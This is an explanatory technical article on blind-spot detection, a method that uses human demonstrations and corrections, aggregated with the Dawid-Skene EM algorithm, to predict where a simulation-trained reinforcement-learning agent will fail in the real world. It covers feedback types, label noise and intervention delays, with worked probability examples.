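# Learning where a simulation-trained agent will fail from human demonstrations and corrections

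## Why an agent trained in simulation cannot find its own blind spots

Blind-spot detection is a machine learning technique for predicting where an agent trained in a simulator will make serious mistakes in the real world. It covers only mistakes that occur because the agent lacks information it needs to choose the right action, and nothing in its training revealed that the information was missing. A person who has that information performs the task or watches the agent perform it, and a second model uses the disagreements between the person and the agent to learn where the agent should ask for help.

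### Learning in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number indicating how well the task is going. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Outside a simulator, the agent seldom perceives the whole state. Its policy can use only an *observation*, which comes from the agent's sensors and the features it computes from their readings.

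Trial and error on a real road is slow, expensive and dangerous, so developers train agents in simulators instead. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once, and they say transfer from simulation played a key role in drone-racing policies that beat human champions. They also note that no simulator is perfect. They call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and distinguish it from the performance gap, the difference in how well the same policy does in each. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines the performance gap as the policy's score in simulation minus its score on hardware. The problem is still open in 2026. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) traces it to mismatches in observations and physical interaction,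 and ranks effects such as friction, contact and actuator delay among the harder ones to eliminate.

Much of that literature concerns simulators that get a known quantity somewhat wrong. The blind spots discussed here arise instead because both the simulator and the agent's features omit something that matters. Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe for successful transfer starts with a simulation that represents all relevant variables, which a designer can follow only by knowing what those variables are.

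*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the failure with a driving agent whose simulator covers driving, turning and stopping but contains no ambulances or fire trucks. When the agent comes near an ambulance on a real road, it "will confidently keep driving" instead of pulling over. In the version of this example in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the agent perceives the ambulance as a big white car, and the right action near a big white car is to keep driving.

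The ambulance example is hypothetical, and the group ran its own tests on simple video games. Real driverless cars do get in the way of emergency crews, though. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator described a "pattern" of such interference and demanded a solution from manufacturers, as Moon reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026). A missing feature is only one of several possible causes, since a car may recognize an ambulance and still handle it badly.

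### What counts as a blind spot

In the simulator, the agent's features describe everything there is. In the real world a situation *s* has properties that those features miss, and the agent receives only an observation *o*. Several situations can produce the same *o*, a condition known as perceptual aliasing. The overseer, a person or a program standing in for one, perceives *s* itself. (The original papers say "oracle", and they allow for an overseer that is another machine with different sensors.)

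The overseer's judgment enters through what the papers call the acceptable function, A. For a real situation *s* and an action *a*, A(*s*, *a*) is 0 if the action is acceptable and 1 if it is unacceptable, so a 1 marks trouble. Write π for the policy that the agent learned in the simulator. An agent observation *o* is then a blind spot if

> there is at least one real situation *s* that produces *o* and for which A(*s*, π(*o*)) = 1.

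Both papers omit the condition that *s* produces *o* from the formula and state it in the sentence below. Without this condition, every observation at which the agent drives on would count as a blind spot, because driving on is unacceptable somewhere in the world.

The overseer chooses how strict A is. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues computed A from action values. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. They counted an action as acceptable if its value was less than a margin δ below the best action's value. Narrowing the margin gives the same agent more blind spots in the same world, so the number of blind spots is undefined until somebody chooses A.

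Because the definition says "at least one," a single situation in which the overseer judges the agent's own action unacceptable is enough to show that the agent's observation is a blind spot. Acceptable judgments can't rule out a blind spot, however many there are, because the next situation that looks the same to the agent may be the bad one. Suppose that one in a thousand of the vehicles the agent perceives as big white cars is an ambulance. After a thousand independent encounters, the chance that the agent has met no ambulance, and so has a spotless record, is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. A majority vote over the labels fails for the same reason. In an example MIT News gives in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, a system acts correctly nine times out of ten, so the vote labels the situation safe even though the tenth case is an ambulance.

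The definition of a blind spot also doesn't depend on frequency. An observation that leads to an unacceptable action once in a million encounters is as much a blind spot as one that does so every second time. A trained model outputs the probability that *o* is a blind spot, meaning that at least one bad situation produces *o*. That probability is easily confused with the probability that the agent's next action will be a mistake, which may be far smaller.

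### More training, and the agent's own doubts

More practice in the same simulator cannot help the driving agent handle ambulances, because the simulator has none. Ramakrishnan and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent that cannot tell two situations apart cannot learn to act optimally in both, however much simulated experience it gets. A policy maps each observation to a choice of action, so two situations that produce the same observation get the same choice. This would remain true if the developers added a thousand ambulances to the simulator but left the agent's features unchanged.

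The claim holds without qualification only when the agent's features are fixed, as in MIT News's example of a car without the sensors to tell an ambulance with flashing lights from a large white car. If a car's camera does record the flashing lights but its neural network never had a reason to use them, simulated ambulances could teach it the difference. Someone would first have to know to add ambulances, though, and the other standard remedies have the same problem. More realistic simulators and training on many randomized variants of a task make an agent more robust to the variations its designers thought of. In their later paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues object that many such methods assume the agent's representation is sufficient for learning and acting.

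Many safety methods have the agent estimate its own uncertainty and slow down or stop where the estimate is high, but this does not help the driving agent near an ambulance. The agent has passed big white cars in the simulator many times, and driving on has always worked, so its prediction of what will happen is precise and, for the simulator, correct. Because the ambulance and the car produce the same observation, any uncertainty score that the agent computes from its current observation is the same for both. Outlier detection fails for the same reason, since a detector cannot separate the two without the feature that distinguishes them.

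Experiments on image classifiers support this in a milder setting, where the inputs differ but the learned features barely reflect the difference. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. A standard detector, which measures how far a new picture lies from the familiar ones in the network's feature space, scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another test, they used a statistical estimate of uncertainty for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. The estimate became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as the number of familiar training pictures grew. With enough familiar data, there is little uncertainty left about the model's parameters,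 so the model also becomes confident on unfamiliar inputs, where that confidence is unjustified.

Larger networks and more training data help a little. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, had learned more of the features that distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. But those features still did not fully separate the two, so on a hard benchmark any detector using them would have an error of more than 5 percent. None of these networks was a reinforcement-learning agent, so the error rates do not carry over to driving, though the same mechanism probably applies. When two situations give exactly the same observation, no experiment is needed to show that an agent cannot tell them apart from that observation alone.

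### Predicting the error instead of retraining the policy

Ramakrishnan and colleagues advise against the usual fix here, which is to retrain the agent on its known mistakes. The agent should pull over and stop when an ambulance is nearby, and otherwise drive at the speed limit. But it gets the same observation from an ambulance as from a big white car, so training it to stop for ambulances also changes what it does near every big white car.

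In imitation learning, an agent learns by copying a teacher. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a learner who copies a better-informed teacher ends up with the average of the teacher's behavior over all the situations that look the same to the learner. If the teacher pulls over only for ambulances, and one in ten of the vehicles that look the same to the learner is an ambulance, a perfect copy pulls over at random one time in ten, so it drives past nine in ten ambulances and stops for one in ten ordinary cars.

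The average can be worse than what an agent without the teacher's knowledge would do on its own. In an example from the same paper, an agent faces several doors. The first gives a reward of 1 and opens with a code that the agent can work out by trial and error. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, but only the teacher knows which is which, and it always chooses the door with the reward of 2. With four doors in all, a learner copying the teacher picks among the three uncoded doors at random and gets −2/3 on average, while an agent that accounted for what it didn't know would enter the code and get 1. The teacher never demonstrates that safe choice because it never needs to. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same problem with exploration, which an expert who already sees everything has no reason to demonstrate. *An Algorithmic Perspective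 on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives a physical example in which a person steers around an obstacle that the robot does not perceive, and the robot learns to make the detour when nothing is there.

These are reasons not to simply retrain the agent on what people do, but they don't rule out every kind of retraining. If one action, such as slowing down and leaving room, is acceptable in every situation that produces the same observation, a policy that takes this action has no blind spot there, and learning from rewards might find it. Every possible policy has a blind spot at an observation only if no action is acceptable in all of those situations. The ambulance example meets this condition because it is defined so that one case requires stopping and the other requires normal speed. A more lenient overseer might accept a crawl in both. Weihs and colleagues recommend a mixture, in which the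 learner imitates the teacher where its observations allow it to reproduce the teacher's choice and learns from rewards elsewhere. For a car, this would mean collecting rewards, and having accidents, in an environment that contains the missing feature.

A model that predicts blind spots avoids the conflict because it only has to recognize that a white vehicle could be an ambulance, not determine whether it is one. The agent can then ask a person, who can see which it is, though it will also ask about many ordinary cars. A map of the blind spots also shows engineers where the representation needs work. Eric Eaton, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania whom MIT News consulted, named improving the representation as the next challenge. Other methods instead use human feedback from real-world runs to change the deployed behavior directly.

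### The assumption behind generalization

People can label only a small share of the observations an agent will ever have, so the predictor must extrapolate to the rest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume this is possible because blind spots correlate with features the agent already has, rather than occurring at random. The agent has no feature for "emergency vehicle", but it perceives size and color, and ambulances tend to be large. A classifier trained on a few examples of unacceptable actions beside large white vehicles can then estimate a higher risk for unlabeled observations that include such vehicles.

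The assumption can fail if the dangerous observations have nothing in common that the agent can perceive. The labels are then informative only about the observations people happened to visit. It can also fail if the hidden danger is equally likely whatever the agent observes, as with a patch of ice that its sensors never detect. Nearly every observation is then a blind spot by definition, so a correct predictor would flag them all and the agent would constantly ask for help. Finally, a correlation may hold where people collected the labels but not elsewhere. For example, a predictor that learned to flag white vehicles because the local ambulances were white would be of little use in a city with yellow ambulances.

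The group's main experiment could not show how often the assumption holds outside the laboratory. It used Catcher, a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit, and added a bad fruit that the agent could not tell from the good kind. The bad fruit fell only on the right-hand side of the screen, and the agent's features included the fruit's horizontal position, so the designers had built in the correlation that the predictor needed.

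The labels come mainly from demonstrations and corrections, and each source has its own kind of error. In a demonstration, the overseer performs the task while the agent compares each action with the one it would have taken. In a correction, the agent performs the task while the overseer watches and steps in when the agent's action is unacceptable.

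## What each type of feedback can reveal in principle

Every label in this method pairs a real situation with a response from the overseer that is relevant to what the agent would do there. What a type of feedback can reveal therefore depends on who picks the situations and what the response records. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues defined five types of feedback that differ only in these two respects, and used the same five in their 2020 paper.

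### The five types as a grid

| Who picks the situations | Label records whether the agent's action is acceptable | Label records only whether the two actions match |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer, by performing the task | Reviewed demonstration (D-A) | Demonstration (D-AM) |
| The agent, by performing the task | Correction (C) | none |
| A random draw | Random situation with judgment (R-A) | Random situation with comparison (R-AM) |

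The letters in parentheses are the papers' abbreviations.

During a demonstration, the agent records a 0 at each step where its own action matches the overseer's and a 1 at each mismatch. In a reviewed demonstration, the overseer afterwards judges whether the agent's action at each mismatch would have been acceptable, and this judgment replaces the 1. Matches need no review because the analysis assumes that the overseer's actions are always acceptable.

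With corrections, the agent records a 1 when the overseer stops it and supplies a different action, and a 0 when the overseer does nothing. The labels from a competent agent's run are therefore mostly zeros.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the two random types unrealistic, since nobody would give feedback at randomly chosen moments. They serve as baselines because standard machine learning assumes independent examples, whereas consecutive steps of a run resemble each other and every policy favors some situations over others. Comparing a demonstration with a random draw that has the same kind of label isolates the effect of which situations are sampled.

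The papers leave one cell of the grid empty. An overseer could fill it by watching the agent perform the task and naming, at every step, the action they would have taken. DAgger, a core algorithm in imitation learning, collects labels of this kind, as Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa explain in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026).

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) draws a more general distinction that matches the difference between the first two rows. A correction responds to behavior the person has observed, so it applies to situations that the agent's own policy produces. A demonstration shows behavior the agent hasn't, and the agent may never be in the same situations.

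### Two sources of label error

All five types of feedback share one source of error, which the papers call state representation noise. The agent groups labels by observation, so it combines labels from different situations that look the same to it. Acceptable labels therefore don't rule out a blind spot.

The other source, action mismatch noise, affects only the right-hand column of the grid. Suppose the overseer changes lanes to pass a slow truck, and the agent would have stayed behind it. Both choices are fine, but the agent records a 1, the label for unacceptable, because they differ. Unacceptable labels are therefore inconclusive under this kind of noise.

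An unreviewed demonstration has both problems, so no single match or mismatch is conclusive. A match shows that the agent's action was acceptable in that situation, but the action may be wrong in other situations that produce the same observation. A mismatch doesn't show that the agent's action was wrong. Reviewing the mismatches fixes the second problem, but fixing the first would require giving the agent the missing feature.

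It is easy to infer more from a label than it supports. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses several of the same feedback types to teach robots to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. With demonstrations, the robot labels any of its actions that don't match the demonstrator's as unacceptable. After a correction, it assumes that every action except the overseer's replacement is unacceptable in that state. This simplification is workable when few actions are safe, but in blind-spot detection it would add many false alarms to the data wherever several actions are acceptable.

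### What a label is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much these errors matter. Let *p* be the probability, before any feedback, that an observation is a blind spot. If it is one, let *q* be the share of visits in which the agent's action is unacceptable. The overseer judges the agent's action correctly at each visit, and the visits are independent. After *n* visits with no correction, the probability that the observation is a blind spot is

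> *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.1, a blind spot shows up in one visit out of ten. The chance of ten clean visits in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, at a blind spot and 100 percent at a safe observation. The formula then gives about 3.7 percent. Ten clean visits remove almost two-thirds of the risk, but about one in 27 observations with such a record is still a blind spot. Getting below 1 percent takes 23 clean visits.

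Rarer failures are much harder to rule out. If only one in a thousand of the big white cars is an ambulance, ten clean visits lower the probability only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, and it takes about 2,400 clean visits to get it below 1 percent.

A single correction, by contrast, raises the probability that an observation is a blind spot to 1, whatever it was before. Under these assumptions, a safe observation never produces an unacceptable action, so it never produces a correction. With *q* = 0.1, the chance of getting at least one correction from a blind spot in ten visits is about 65 percent.

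A mismatch is worth far less. Suppose that the agent's action differs from the overseer's in 40 percent of visits to a blind spot and in 30 percent of visits to a safe observation. One mismatch then raises the probability from 0.1 to

> (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.13.

One match lowers the probability to about 0.09. Ten visits with four mismatches, the average for a blind spot, leave it at about 0.12. Even a hundred visits with forty mismatches raise it only to 0.52. An agent may visit the same observation a hundred times in a simple video game, but it is unlikely to do so if its observations are camera images.

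When failures are rare, the mismatch rate at a blind spot must be close to the rate at a safe state. A competent overseer always acts differently from the agent when the agent's action is unacceptable, so every such visit produces a mismatch. Suppose that on other visits, mismatches occur at the ordinary rate *m* at which two acceptable actions differ. If the agent's action is unacceptable on a fraction *q* of visits to a blind spot, the mismatch rate there is *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*. With *m* = 0.3, a rate of 0.4 means that the agent's action is unacceptable on one visit in seven. For the one-in-a-thousand ambulance, the rate would be 0.3007, and a mismatch would raise the probability of a blind spot from 10 percent to 10.02 percent.

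These examples treat *p* and the error rates as known. In practice, the system has to estimate them from the same unreliable labels, which is what label aggregation does.

### Situations that never receive a label

The arithmetic also holds only if the bad situation turns up as often during feedback as it will later. With demonstrations, it may never turn up. Let *d*(*s*) be the share of steps that a policy spends in situation *s*. A run of *n* steps yields, on average, *n* × *d*(*s*) labels there, so more feedback helps when *d*(*s*) is small but positive, and doesn't help when it is zero.

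Ramakrishnan and colleagues show how this happens in their two games. In Catcher, the agent has learned in the simulator to move under every fruit. The overseer can see which fruits are bad and avoids them, so the demonstrations include no situations with the paddle near a bad fruit, even though the agent's policy will move it there.

The other game is a variant of Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through the gaps between pipes. In the simulator, the agent learned to fly high and swoop down at the last moment. In the version that stands in for the real world, some pipes are copper, but the agent cannot tell which ones. Copper pipes near the ground can cause heavy wind, so the bird should approach them low. A demonstrator who knows this flies low from the start, so high approaches to copper pipes never get labeled.

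For the agent, this gap can be worse than having no data. In Catcher, the demonstrator does move under good fruits, which look the same to the agent as bad ones. The actions match, so the agent collects acceptable labels for a state that is actually a blind spot. Under the formula above, ten of these labels would cut the probability from 10 percent to 3.7 percent. It should stay at 10 percent, because a demonstrator who avoids every bad fruit produces the same ten labels whether or not bad fruits exist.

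Reviewing the mismatches does not help, because it changes the labels but not the set of situations. It can even remove a label that was useful by accident. When the agent is far from a bad fruit, it would move toward the fruit while the demonstrator moves away, so the agent records a mismatch. A lenient overseer who reviews this mismatch will accept the agent's move, because the agent still has plenty of time to turn back. That judgment is correct, but it removes the label that would have made the agent ask for help as it headed into situations that no demonstration covers. The group measured how much this matters in experiments with a simulated overseer.

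Corrections can provide labels closer to the danger than demonstrations do. When the agent heads for the bad fruit, the overseer lets it approach until the next action would be unacceptable, then steers it away. In Flappy Bird, the overseer lets the bird climb a little and steps in before it goes too far. This yields conclusive labels at the edge of the dangerous region, in situations that the agent's own policy reaches. Situations beyond the edge get no labels because the overseer keeps the agent from reaching them.

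This matters when a task begins inside the region, as it sometimes did in Catcher, or when the predictor misses part of the edge. Otherwise, the agent asks for help at every point where it could enter and never needs to know what is inside. An overseer could learn what happens inside by letting the agent continue and recording its mistakes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did this in their games for comparison, but they rule it out for the real world because the agent would have accidents. Random draws also reach every situation in principle, but on a real road somebody would have to stage the dangerous ones.

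### Why a strict overseer makes the two types nearly alike

How close a corrected agent gets to danger depends on the overseer's standard. Ramakrishnan and colleagues ranked every possible mistake in a game by how much value it would lose, then set the overseer's threshold at a chosen percentile. Their lenient overseer objected only to the worst 5 percent of mistakes in Catcher (the 95th percentile) and the worst 30 percent in Flappy Bird. The strict overseer accepted only the best action.

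With a strict overseer, there is almost no difference between demonstrations and corrections. Suppose a demonstration and a corrected run start in the same situation, and only one action is best. If the agent would choose that action, both runs take it and record a 0. If the agent would choose any other action, both runs still take the best one, because the demonstrator chooses it or the corrector substitutes it. The demonstration records a mismatch and the corrected run records a correction, which are the same label. Unless chance makes the outcomes differ, both runs then reach the same next situation, where the same reasoning applies.

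So a strict corrector keeps the agent on the demonstrator's path, provided each correction replaces the agent's action before it takes effect. The corrections then cover roughly the same situations as the demonstrations. Under the same strict standard, any mismatch between the agent's action and the demonstrator's means the agent's action is unacceptable, with no need for review, unless two actions tie for best, when the mismatch may be harmless.

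Pronovost and colleagues prove a related result about robots that learn only from when an expert intervenes. They describe each policy by how often it visits each combination of situation and action, and ask which policies trigger the fewest interventions. If the expert always has one preferred action and intervenes at every deviation from it, only the expert's own pattern of visits minimizes interventions, because a policy that never triggers one must act like the expert in every situation it reaches and so reaches the same situations equally often. If the expert objects only to one bad action in one situation, a large set of policies minimizes interventions, and many of them may be useless. In a simulated moon landing where the expert intervened only when the craft descended too quickly near the ground, a learner trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground.

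The theorem assumes a learner that can choose its action based on the true situation. An agent with a missing feature can't do this, so even the strictest interventions would not teach the driving agent to stop for ambulances. But strict interventions still reveal what the overseer would do, while lenient ones reveal only which actions the overseer will tolerate. Knowing what a lenient overseer will tolerate is often more useful for finding serious blind spots, and corrections provide this information while demonstrations don't.

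### Silence read as approval

All of this assumes what the 2018 paper states about the zeros in a corrected run: "no feedback means that the agent's action is acceptable." In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that a person who supervises a household robot and chooses not to take over shows that the robot's actions were good enough, and that a method that learns only from the moments of takeover discards this information. This is right up to a point, but how much the information helps depends on how reliably people step in when they should.

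*RLIF* (2023), which presents a method for learning from interventions, includes a simple model of an imperfect overseer. The overseer wants to step in when the agent's action is worse than the expert's by more than a margin δ, and then does so with probability β. The margin sets how strict the overseer is, and 1 − β is the chance of a missed correction. In the earlier example, including β raises the probability that a visit to a blind spot draws no correction from 1 − *q* to 1 − *qβ*. With β = 0.5, the probability of a blind spot after ten uncorrected visits is 6.2 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for a perfect overseer.

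Independent misses like these only slow learning. If an overseer always misses one kind of situation, β is zero there, and more visits add no information, just as they add none where a demonstrator never goes.

The opposite mistake, correcting an acceptable action, does more damage. Suppose an overseer interrupts one acceptable action in a hundred. A single correction then raises the probability of a blind spot from 10 percent to about 55 percent. If the overseer never interrupted acceptable actions, the same correction would make a blind spot certain.

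Missed corrections are also unlikely to be random. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's own model, a person decides whether to step in before seeing the robot's next action, by comparing what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. The probability of an intervention is

> Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − *c*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and *c* stands for the effort of intervening. The stakes enter through the values. People are quicker to stop a robot that is moving fast toward a glass jar than toward a plastic one.

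This model suggests that overseers who trust the agent may not intervene at its blind spots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pulling over for an ambulance has a value of 10, driving on has a value of 0, and *c* is 2. An overseer who is sure that the car will drive on intervenes almost certainly. An overseer who is 90 percent sure that the car will pull over expects a value of 9 from it and intervenes with probability Φ(−1), or 16 percent. This overseer sees the ambulance plainly and has no particular reason to suspect that the car doesn't. So the people who trust the agent most, perhaps because it has driven well for weeks, are the most likely not to intervene just before it fails in a new way. An overseer who sees the car drive on will still react, but late.

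A correction that arrives a few steps late produces two labeling errors. The observation where the mistake occurred keeps its acceptable label, and a later observation, where the agent acted acceptably, is labeled unacceptable. If the system treats every correction as conclusive, it permanently marks that later observation as a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work.

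For *GAINS* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues collected 100 videos of a robot failing at manipulation tasks and had two operators watch each video five times and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, a third of a second. For one operator, 13 percent differed by over 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, which is 33 steps for an agent that acts ten times a second. The same people watched the same videos, so the spread does not come from differences between robots or situations. Some of it may come from the repetition, since a viewer who has already seen the failure knows where to look.

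In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot and told it to stop when it made a mistake. For errors in the first step of the task, the stop command came an average of 5.1 seconds after the robot began the action (range 2.4 to 12.7 seconds). These figures overstate pure reaction time because they were measured from the start of the action, possibly before anyone could tell that it was wrong. But an agent that has to decide which of its actions an interruption refers to must account for the whole interval.

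The delay also varies systematically from person to person. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices differed significantly in timing from both intermediate and experienced users. Novices intervened on clear cues, such as a robot stuck near a wall. Familiarity with the robot led people to give it more time to recover. An expert who lets ten seconds pass without intervening may therefore be waiting to see whether the robot recovers rather than approving of its behavior.

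*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested what happens when a learning method ignores this. Human overseers supervised simulated cars, and some of their interventions came late without any instruction to delay. Sometimes the overseers "simply did not react in time", and sometimes they may have waited to see whether the car would recover. One of the methods compared was Expert Intervention Learning, which counts situations without an intervention as good, according to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026). Zhu and colleagues made a generous allowance for delay in this method, counting situations as good only if they came more than 30 steps before an intervention.

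On a busy four-lane highway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in every run. A method that learned only from the overseers' actions and ignored their silence did so in 85 percent of runs. Zhu and colleagues' method, which accounts for the delay, reduced this to 34 percent. They attribute the first policy's failures to over-optimism, meaning that the learner rated situations that led to crashes as good because nobody had objected in time.

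The result varied by setting. At a simulated roundabout, the method that reads silence as approval failed in 30 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for the method that ignores it. At an intersection, the two were about equal. Even a slow overseer's silence evidently carries some information. These experiments trained driving policies, so the failure rates don't directly measure how well blind-spot models perform, but a blind-spot model would learn from the same mislabeled situations.

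Delayed interventions lower the learner's performance even when it ignores periods without intervention. Zhu and colleagues used a simulated overseer and a simulated humanoid robot to train the same method on equally large sets of interventions with low, average and high delay. The average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. Late interventions show the learner how to recover from a bad position but reveal much less about how to avoid it.

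Their remedy is to read silence as something weaker than approval. They assume that an overseer adds up the agent's recent errors and steps in when the total exceeds a tolerance α, which rises as the overseer's attention drops. Silence means only that the total stayed below α. After each intervention, the overseer rates how late it was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened. The learner uses these ratings to rank stretches of driving. A stretch that made a tolerant overseer step in ranks as worse than one that a stricter overseer let pass.

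Under this model, unlike under the acceptable function A(*s*, *a*), a car that drifts slightly at each of twenty steps may provoke an intervention at the twentieth, though no single action was unacceptable. Pronovost and colleagues similarly describe actions that never draw an intervention themselves but lead to situations where one is unavoidable. In both cases the problem is real, but the correction marks the point where the overseer lost patience, which may not be where the agent first lacked the information it needed.

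The other solution is to request feedback. In Anand and Saisubramanian's system, the robot chooses the situations in which it requests feedback, and each type of feedback has a probability of getting a response. If the person doesn't respond, the robot's estimate of how informative that type is doesn't change. Anand and Saisubramanian do assume that any feedback the robot receives is immediate and accurate. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that people volunteer from feedback that a system requests, and note that the meaning of a missing response depends on which kind it is. Reviewed demonstrations already work by request, because the overseer answers for every disagreement and nobody has to interpret a missing response. But the questions come only from situations that the demonstrator was willing to enter.

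## How disagreements become a trained predictor

Every type of feedback gives the agent the same kind of record, a list of its observations with the labels each has collected. An observation of a big white car straight ahead might have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means "unacceptable".

Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn this record into a blind-spot model. They first use the labels to estimate whether each visited observation is a blind spot. They then train a classifier on those estimates so that it can also score unlabeled observations, and set a cutoff score above which the agent asks for help. The procedure is the same for all five types of feedback, except for one detail in the estimation.

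### Estimating which observations are blind spots

An observation can have labels of both kinds, so the system has to combine them into one label. The group does this with an algorithm from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how often observers make errors in recording a patient's response when nobody knows the true response.

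The error rates could be calculated by counting labels if the true blind spots were known, but using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each observation is a blind spot requires the error rates. Neither is known, so the algorithm starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two calculations until the numbers stop changing. This procedure is called expectation maximization (EM).

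It estimates the share *p* of observations that are blind spots, known as the prior, and a confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each label for each true class:

| True class | Acceptable label | Unacceptable label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − *e* | *e* |
| Blind spot | 1 − *b* | *b* |

Suppose observation *i* has *nᵢ* labels, of which *kᵢ* are unacceptable, and write *wᵢ* for the current probability that it is a blind spot. The starting guess for *wᵢ* is simply *kᵢ*/*nᵢ*. One update, the M step, recomputes the prior and the matrix from all *N* visited observations:

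> *p* = Σ *wᵢ* / *N*
>
> *b* = Σ *wᵢkᵢ* / Σ *wᵢnᵢ*
>
> *e* = Σ (1 − *wᵢ*)*kᵢ* / Σ (1 − *wᵢ*)*nᵢ*

These are weighted counts. An observation with *w* = 0.9 contributes nine-tenths of its labels to the blind-spot row and one-tenth to the safe row. The other update, the E step, puts the new numbers into Bayes' rule. For an observation with *n* labels, *k* of them unacceptable,

> *w* = *p* *b*ᵏ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [*p* *b*ᵏ(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − *p*) *e*ᵏ(1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

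In an invented example, 100 observations have 100 labels each. Twenty of the observations have 40 unacceptable labels each, and the other 80 have 10 each. The starting guesses for the two groups are 0.4 and 0.1. The first M step gives a prior of 0.16, with unacceptable labels in 25 percent of visits to blind spots and 14 percent of visits to safe observations. Those rates are too close together because the guesses still mix the two groups. With so many labels, though, they are enough for the E step to move the 20 observations almost to 1 and the 80 to about 0.0003. The next M step then gives a prior of 0.2 and rates of 40 and 10 percent, even though the algorithm was not given the identity of the blind spots. With fewer labels it needs many more rounds, and Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure".

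Now take an observation that the agent has visited only ten times, with four unacceptable labels. The same prior and rates give

> 0.2 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ / (0.2 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.85.

The algorithm gives this observation an 85 percent chance of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would label it safe by six to four. The estimate is high because four unacceptable labels in ten is typical of a blind spot and rare at a safe observation. Each unacceptable label multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 4 (0.4/0.1), while each acceptable one multiplies them by only two-thirds (0.6/0.9).

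| Unacceptable labels in ten | Probability of a blind spot | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | safe |
| 2 | 14% | safe |
| 3 | 48% | safe |
| 4 | 85% | safe |
| 5 | 97% | tie |
| 6 | 99.5% | blind spot |

In effect, the algorithm replaces the majority vote's threshold of one-half with one that it derives from the data. Here it would flag an observation if at least four of ten labels, or 24 of a hundred, were unacceptable. With ten visits to each observation, it would flag 62 percent of the blind spots and 1 percent of the safe observations. The majority vote would flag 17 percent of the blind spots after ten visits and only about 2 percent after a hundred, because with more feedback the share of unacceptable labels settles near 40 percent and rarely exceeds half.

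*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves when a majority vote becomes reliable as votes accumulate. Enough voters must be right more than half the time on each class separately, including the rare one. A blind spot that draws unacceptable labels in only 40 percent of visits doesn't meet this condition.

### When one unacceptable label is enough

In corrections and reviewed demonstrations, the overseer judges the agent's own action. By the definition of a blind spot, an accurate overseer never gives a safe observation an unacceptable label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix the safe row of the matrix at (1, 0) before seeing any data, meaning 100 percent acceptable labels and 0 percent unacceptable. The algorithm then estimates only *p* and *b*.

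When *e* is zero, a single unacceptable label removes the safe term from the E step and raises the probability of a blind spot to 1. If all the labels are acceptable, the E step becomes the formula for uncorrected visits in the previous section, except that the algorithm estimates the prior and the failure rate instead of taking them as given.

With the safe row fixed, the algorithm therefore detects the case that MIT News uses to argue against a majority vote, in which the agent acts acceptably nine times out of ten. With the mismatch rates from the worked case instead, one unacceptable label in ten leaves the probability at 3 percent.

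The same shortcut doesn't work for action mismatches, because they also occur at safe observations. If they occur in 10 percent of visits to safe observations, 65 percent of those observations will have at least one mismatch after ten visits, and with a fixed row the algorithm would label all of them blind spots. For unreviewed demonstrations, the algorithm therefore estimates both rows.

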